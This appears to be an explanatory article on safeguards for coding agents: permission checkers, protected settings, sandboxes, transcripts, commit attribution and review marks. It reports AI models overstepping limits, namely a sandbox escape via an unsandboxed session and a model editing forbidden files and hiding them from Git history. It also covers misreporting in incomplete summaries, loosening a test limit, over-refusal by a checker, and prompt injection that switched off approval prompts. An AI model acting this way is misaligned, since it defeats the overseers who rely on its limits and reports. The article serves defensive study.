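Many developers do not want to approve every command, so Claude Code and Codex offer an automatic mode in which a second model, the permission checker, approves or blocks actions. Yang and colleagues tested these checkers by resubmitting actions the agents had proposed, without carrying them out.

| Checker's errors on the same actions | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
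| Approved out-of-scope actions, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Approved out-of-scope actions, with scope statement | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Blocked permitted actions, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Blocked permitted actions, with scope statement | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The rates cannot be used to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. The counts are also small, at 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code and 84 for Codex.

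Some of the remaining errors have identifiable causes. Claude Code's checker does not read tool output, so if the agent cancels a job by its number, the checker cannot see who owns the job. Codex's checker does read tool output, but it weighs authority against risk. In one run with the scope statements, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them. Its stated reasons usually included that the action was small or reversible.

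Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the checker did not solve the problem. Claude Code approved only 1 of the 24 out-of-scope actions, but this was because the model refused all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and the harness treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

Automatic approval is therefore only partly an enforced limit. The harness carries out the checker's decision regardless of what the agent tries to do, but that decision still depends on how a model interprets a text.

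### When an agent can change its own settings

A settings file avoids this dependence because ordinary software enforces it. But an agent that can edit the file can remove its own limits.

Until August 2025, GitHub Copilot in VS Code could write to a project settings file without asking, and that file also controlled whether its actions needed approval (CVE-2025-53773). An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to make the agent switch off the approval prompts, which otherwise worked as intended. Microsoft fixed the flaw that month.

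Claude Code and Codex both protect their own settings, according to their 2026 documentation. Claude Code does not automatically accept edits to `.git`, to most of the `.claude` folder, which holds its project settings, or to certain files that run when a user opens a terminal. Codex's sandbox keeps `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only even when the agent can edit the rest of the project. Users can turn these protections off unless an administrator has prevented it.

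| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Protected paths | `.git`, most of `.claude`, some editor and terminal settings | `.git`, `.codex`, `.agents` |
| What administrators can lock | Permission rules, permitted hooks, and whether users may skip approvals | Which approval and sandbox modes users may choose |
| Hooks | A script can block an action before it runs | A script can block many actions before they run |
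| Sandbox | Optional; covers shell commands and the programs they start | On by default for commands; limits writing to the project and blocks the network |
| What the automatic checker reads | User messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus shortened tool output; it can also run read-only queries |

Neither product's list includes AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in the project's top folder. An agent with permission to edit the project can usually edit its own instructions too, and some agents add rules this way.

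A hook does the same thing every time, but it can only catch what its author anticipated. If a hook looks for `git push` in each command, it will miss a push inside a script that the agent runs. In a sandbox, the operating system applies the same limits to every program a command starts, however the command is worded. But these limits don't account for a file's value, so a sandbox that lets the agent write anywhere in the project would let it delete `.env.old` along with unneeded files.

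These protections also have to be switched on. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes how a developer repeatedly strengthened a rule in AGENTS.md that required agents to have a permit. None of the edits changed what the next agent did. The project also had hooks, but someone had to install them, and the agents that most needed them were the least likely to install them.

Protection for a path needs to cover every tool that can reach it. In a user-forum thread, *Agent cannot edit .replit file however Assistant can*, a customer reports that Replit's Agent could not edit the `.replit` settings file, but another assistant in the same application could.

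Text that resembles a settings file can also give a false sense of security. Agent Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs them. A skill can declare which capabilities it needs, but the standard does not require products to enforce the declaration (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's online service, but in Claude Code it runs with the user's full privileges unless the user has turned on isolation. A user who approves a skill once may not get another prompt before it reads files or opens network connections.

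### Keeping limits out of the agent's reach

The Copilot flaw suggests that coding agents should not be able to change the files that define their limits.

The principle would not have saved Lemkin's database, because no software was enforcing a limit that the agent could have loosened. The PocketOS agent did not need to change its rules either. It was limited by the token's permissions, which Railway stored on its own servers where the agent could not edit them, but PocketOS had set those permissions too wide and left the token where the agent could find it. An agent's reach therefore includes every credential it can read as well as the files it can edit. In the tests that followed the Downloads case, Codex escaped its sandbox by starting a second session without one, so the principle also has to cover the options an agent can use to launch other programs.

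The principle is still useful because it keeps a limit in place once someone has set it. A person can then check the settings at the start of a session and expect them to be the same at the end.

Strict protection is inconvenient. A Codex session that cannot write to `.git` needs approval to save a commit. Anthropic's long-running agents commit after every feature, and the agents that built the C compiler used commits to claim their tasks. Under the same restriction, somebody would have to approve each of these commits, or the team would have to grant an exception. Gates can also fail. Meiklejohn describes one that locked everyone out of the project, and the branch's history filled with commits made only to renew the gate's proofs.

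Some files, such as progress notes and memory, are useless if the agent cannot write to them. Others mix content the agent has to edit with content it should leave alone. In Anthropic's feature list, a JSON file, the agent has to change `passes` but should never change `steps`, so making the whole file read-only would stop the work. A team could put the test steps in a separate read-only file, or use a hook that rejects edits to any field other than `passes`.

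Instruction files need a similar division. An agent can often correct an outdated build command, so a team can let it propose such changes in a pull request for a person to accept or reject. A ban on deleting live data belongs in a settings rule or, better, in the database account's permissions, where editing CLAUDE.md does not affect it.

Research on self-improving harnesses makes the strongest case for allowing edits. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe systems that analyze their own failures and rewrite the software around the model, including its memory, tools, control rules and the tests the agent runs before it stops. These systems couldn't improve themselves if all of that were locked. But Shah and Kathrotia require the grading scripts and logs to stay in read-only storage outside the sandbox, since the system could otherwise raise its score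 by altering the grader or inventing results. They also require each new version to do at least as well as the original on a separate set of tasks before it goes into use.

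## How people find out what an agent did

Limits that an agent cannot edit prevent some actions, but the operator still has to find out what the agent did within those limits. The operator can use the agent's own summary, the session transcript that the harness keeps, the Git history, and the marks that some projects ask agents to leave in their contributions.

### One change in four records

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an invoice program whose export loses the last row. The agent corrects `export.py`. One test then fails because it takes three seconds and its limit is two, so the agent raises the limit to twenty. It also deletes `sample.db`, a database of test invoices that it mistakes for junk. Git does not track that file because the developer configured Git to ignore databases. The project's AGENTS.md has an instruction for agents to add a line to the README. A person should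 delete that line after reviewing the change.

| Record | Who writes it | Who could alter it | What it contains here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary or progress note | The agent | The agent, and anyone else who can edit the text | "Fixed the missing row. All tests pass." |
| Session transcript | The harness | Any person or program that can write where the harness stores it | All three actions and the test results |
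| Commit history | Git, from what the agent or developer commits | The agent before the commit leaves the machine; afterwards, whoever controls the shared repository | The changes to `export.py` and the time limit, under the developer's name |
| Requested mark | The agent, if it follows the instruction | The agent and the developer | A line in the README, until someone deletes it |

Both sentences in the summary are true, but a developer who reads only the summary will not learn about the time limit or the database. The diff shows the new limit but not the missing database. The transcript records both changes, but the developer has to find one deletion among all the other commands. The transcript also cannot show whether anyone reviewed the result. The README line is supposed to show that, but if the developer deletes it without reading the diff, the pull request looks the same as a reviewed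 one.

### What agents say about their own work

A summary takes the least time to read, but like a progress file, it relies entirely on the agent's own account. A summary can also be accurate and still leave out what matters. In the experiment with outdated instruction files, Claude Code reported the conflict in almost every reply, whichever convention it had used.

An agent's statement can sound like the result of a check that it never made. The Apache Software Foundation gives the example of an agent that writes "no third party material" in a commit message without checking. It recommends that agents record what they used and what they found, so that the contributor can answer questions about third-party material.

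Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, compared what agents said with what they changed. They chose refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does, because the task has no natural end. They ran Claude Code with two models and Codex with three, all on code that left little to improve: 50 short solutions to standard algorithm problems and ten highly graded student programs, all in Java. Each run went as follows:

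1. A second model, playing an inexperienced developer, asked the agent to refactor the program. It was not allowed to say what to change, where or why.
2. The agent replied and edited the code, or left it alone.
3. The researchers saved the new version and counted the changed lines.
4. The simulated developer asked again in the same session, until the agent had taken ten turns.

Agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns. Most of the improvement in code quality came in the first turn, so most later edits did little to improve the code.

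The researchers also searched each turn's reply and reasoning for phrases that meant the agent was stopping, for example because the code was already good enough, and checked whether the agent had edited the code in that same turn. On the student programs, Claude Opus 4.8 had edited the code in 71.7% of such turns, averaged over the ten programs. No other model reached half that rate. On the algorithm problems, the figure was 36.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24.3% for Opus 4.8, 16.0% for GPT-5.4, and 4.0% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

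The figures probably overstate how often agents contradicted themselves. The phrase search flagged about 600 turns, and the agent had edited the code in about 170 of them. The researchers counted those 170 turns as false alarms when they measured the search's accuracy, but as contradictions when they measured the agents' consistency. Some were surely real contradictions, but an accurate reply such as "I removed a duplicate line, and nothing else needs changing" could also trigger the search. The two researchers who sorted replies by hand worked on turns without edits, so their results don't show how many of the 170 were real contradictions.

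The rates are also a poor way to rank the models. GPT-5.4 never left an algorithm program unchanged before the tenth turn, so any earlier turn in which it said it was stopping must also have included an edit. Its average of 16.0% probably means that it said so in few of the programs and that the researchers counted the rest as zero.

Another result, which does not depend on the phrase search, comes from the algorithm problems. Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged after about three turns on average, earlier than any other model. When the requests continued, it resumed editing and changed 6.7 times as many lines as the original program contained. This was not deception, because it was doing what the user asked. But a developer who read "the code is already well-refactored" on the third turn and stopped checking would have been wrong about the program by the tenth.

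Jiang and colleagues call their simulated developer semi-adversarial, and few people would ask for the same thing ten times without giving a reason. Their comparison is still useful in ordinary work because it needs only the transcript and the diff. A program could flag every turn where the agent reports no changes but the diff is not empty. It would miss the summary of the invoice fix, which omits two changes but does not deny them.

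### Session transcripts

The harness writes the transcript during the session, so its contents do not depend on what the agent reports. In the invoice example, the transcript contains the command that deleted `sample.db`, which the summary omits.

The transcript records what passed between the model and its tools, so it can omit some of what happened. If the agent had run a script called `cleanup.sh`, the transcript might contain only the script's name and a line of output, and the developer would have to open the script to learn what it deleted. Agents can also shorten the output before it reaches the transcript, as Sonnet did when it displayed only the last lines of a failed test command. The AGENTS.md of systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, requires agents to let builds and tests display their full output, because the developers need it to diagnose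 failures.

On a developer's own machine, transcripts are ordinary files in the home folder, under `.claude/projects` for Claude Code and `.codex/sessions` for Codex. In early 2026, Claude Code deleted transcripts after 30 days by default, though users could change the period. A developer who discovers in March that test invoices disappeared in January may have lost the only record of the deletion.

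Whether an agent can change its session transcripts depends mainly on the sandbox. An agent's commands normally run under the developer's account and can change any file the developer can, including the transcript of the current session. Codex's default sandbox prevents this. A Claude Code user who has not turned on the sandbox relies mainly on the approval rules. A team can reduce the risk by copying transcripts to another machine while the agent works.

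### A log outside the agent's environment

Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents has kept the log separate from the agent's files since launching in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an earlier design put the harness, the log, and the files the agent worked on in one container. The company's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes running the harness alongside the agent's files as a common choice.

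If the container failed, the log was lost with it. From outside the container, engineers could see only a live stream of events, in which a bug in the harness looked the same as a lost network packet or a dead container. To learn more, they had to open a command line inside the container, but it often held a customer's data, so in practice they could not investigate.

The new design has three separate parts:

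| Part | What it does | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Runs the agent's commands and holds its files | The harness reports an error to the model, which can ask for a new sandbox |
| Harness | Calls the model, passes commands to the sandbox and writes events to the log | A new harness reads the log and continues from the last event |
| Session log | Stores every event in order | It does not depend on the other two |

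The log is append-only, so the harness can add entries but not change or remove earlier ones. If the invoice agent worked in this service and deleted everything in its sandbox, the delete command would still be in the log. The log also keeps the original messages when the harness condenses a long conversation for the model, so a person can compare the summary with the originals.

The separate log should offer some protection against tampering, because the agent's commands run in the sandbox and the log is outside it, though Anthropic presents it only as a way to recover from crashes. Anthropic does describe the handling of passwords and access tokens as a security measure. In the old design, an attacker only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read the tokens stored in its own container. The attacker could then have used them to start new, unrestricted sessions and hand work over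 to those. The first session's log would have shown at most the handover. In the new design, the sandbox can't reach the tokens either.

Log entries can still be incomplete under this arrangement. The sandbox receives a command and returns text, so a script that changes forty files and prints "done" can be logged as one command and one word of output. The customer also has to rely on Anthropic, which runs both the log and the harness that writes to it.

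### Names and trailers in the commit history

Git takes the author name and email address for each commit from settings on the machine and doesn't check them. An agent's commits therefore carry the developer's name by default.

Many projects deal with this through trailers, which are lines with a fixed label at the end of a commit message. "Co-authored-by", followed by a name and an email address, credits a second author, and GitHub displays that author next to the first. For the invoice fix, the author line could name the developer and the trailer could name Claude, but the commit would not show which of them had raised the time limit. A trailer is also ordinary text, so a contributor can leave it out, delete it or add a false one.

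Projects disagree about whether and how a commit message should credit an AI model. In March 2026, systemd's AGENTS.md required contributors to disclose AI-generated code in the commit message and suggested a "Co-developed-by" trailer naming the model. A template policy from Scientific Python allows only people as co-authors and credits AI in a separate "Assisted-by" trailer that names the harness and the model. It also bars AI from signing off on commits, which is how contributors to many projects confirm that they have the right to submit the code. Drupal's *Operator Rules for LLM Tools* prohibits all of these trailers for AI and reserves them for human co-authors.

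The Kubernetes project requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids commit trailers that credit an AI tool. A participant in the Linux kernel mailing-list thread *Re: coding-assistants: simplify attribution* quoted that policy in July 2026. The participant saw little value in the "Assisted-by" trailer but wanted contributors to provide the information somewhere outside the permanent Git history.

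The kernel's maintainers took a similar view in October, when they dropped the requirement to add the trailer (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*). The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, according to the Linux news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). The suggestion was to put this information in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches and does not become part of the commit.

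LPAR, a personal blog, objects that if serious defects turn up later, it will be hard to tell whether they came from AI-generated code. This is a real drawback, although a determined person could still find the cover letter in the mailing list's archive. With a trailer, one search of the Git history would find every declared case. The US Copyright Office expects people who register a partly AI-generated work to identify the human part, and LPAR also raises the concern that the kernel's licence will be impossible to enforce in the United States if nobody can do so.

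The code in a commit is harder to falsify than the names on it. Git identifies each commit by a hash calculated from its contents and the previous commit's hash. If an agent rewrites an old commit, that commit and all later ones get new hashes, and anyone with another copy of the repository can notice the mismatch. Before the agent pushes its work, there may be no other copy, so it can replace its commits freely.

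The history can also lose detail for harmless reasons. Many teams combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it. In the refactoring study, GPT-5.4 added and later removed an average of 13 classes, methods and similar elements per algorithm program. A diff between the first and last versions would show none of them, so they were visible only because each turn had its own commit.

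An agent can also leave changes out of the record on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that in one case the model edited files it had no permission to change and then made sure the edits would not appear in the Git history. A clean history therefore does not prove that an agent changed nothing else. A separate log of the agent's commands could reveal such edits if someone checked it.

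### Marks for unreviewed contributions

Maintainers of open-source projects have to decide how much time a stranger's pull request deserves, usually without any of the contributor's transcripts. In September 2026, two Linux projects began using AGENTS.md to find contributions that no person had read. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes both, drawing on the projects' files and reporting by the news site Phoronix.

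The first was NetworkManager, which handles network connections on Linux computers. Josephine Pfeiffer, one of its maintainers, added a rule to AGENTS.md that bots must include the word "biblioklept" (a book thief) in any message they write to the project, including commit messages, merge request descriptions and replies to reviewers. People discussing network software have almost no reason to use the word, so the project's automated checks can search every submission for it.

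systemd's version marks the code. Its AGENTS.md tells an agent that changes any source file to put a note at the top of the README: "Remove this line to confirm you've reviewed this PR before submitting." The rule says that a person must remove the note by hand. It appeared in the second release candidate of version 262, and the final version, which Whittaker (2026), in *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements*, covers for Linux Journal, followed on 22 September.

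Both projects allow AI-generated code, but they want to avoid patches that take a contributor two minutes to produce and leave the maintainers responsible for the code for years. systemd already required thorough human review of AI output, but maintainers had no quick way to see whether it had happened. The marks are also more dependable than software that guesses from style whether a model wrote a text, because an ordinary search can find an exact word or line.

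The two marks support slightly different conclusions. If the README note is still there when a pull request reaches systemd, the contributor either has not reviewed the change or has not bothered to confirm the review. "Biblioklept" shows that a model wrote the message. It also suggests that nobody read the message closely, since most people would wonder about the word. The contributor may still have examined the code carefully.

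A maintainer learns much less from a missing mark. The contributor may have written the code without an agent, reviewed the agent's work properly, or deleted the mark without reading anything. The agent may also never have received the instruction. Claude Code did not yet read AGENTS.md directly when Churchill's article appeared on 12 September, although the article calls it the one file a coding agent "is guaranteed to read".

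Developers had already discussed the idea in October 2025, when someone proposed an AGENTS.md for Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network, that would ask agents to add an "Assisted-by" line. In the discussion, *doc: add AGENTS.md* (2025), the contributor l0rinc objected that a language model is only a tool, and that nobody lists their code editor or the books they consulted. If the worry was that people would paste in code without adapting it, l0rinc thought the project should treat that code like code copied from a website. Another contributor, kanzure, called this kind of hidden test for AI clever but agreed with the objection.

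This argument is stronger against disclosure in general than against systemd's note. The note is meant to show whether a person has checked the work, and a contributor who has checked it can remove the note and doesn't have to mention the tool. NetworkManager's word is closer to what l0rinc disliked because, unless the contributor removes it, it marks text as machine-written even if they have read and approved every sentence.

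The marks work because agents follow instructions in other people's repositories, but Churchill warns that attackers rely on the same behaviour. To an agent, an instruction to insert an unrelated word into a message looks rather like a prompt injection. If developers train models to be more suspicious of such instructions, fewer agents will leave the mark. Churchill recommends that agents follow harmless guidance in other people's repositories, including instructions to leave these marks, but that no file in those repositories should be able to give an agent additional permissions.

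Removing either mark takes a few seconds. The rules are in public files, so a contributor can learn to delete the README line or to find and delete one word in the message. The contributor can also tell the agent to leave the mark out, and the agent will probably comply because a user's direct request takes priority over an instruction file. systemd requires a person to delete the note, but this is only a written rule, and an agent asked to prepare the pull request for submission might delete the note itself. The marks will mostly catch people who submit an agent's work without looking at it, and maintainers still have to read unmarked contributions.
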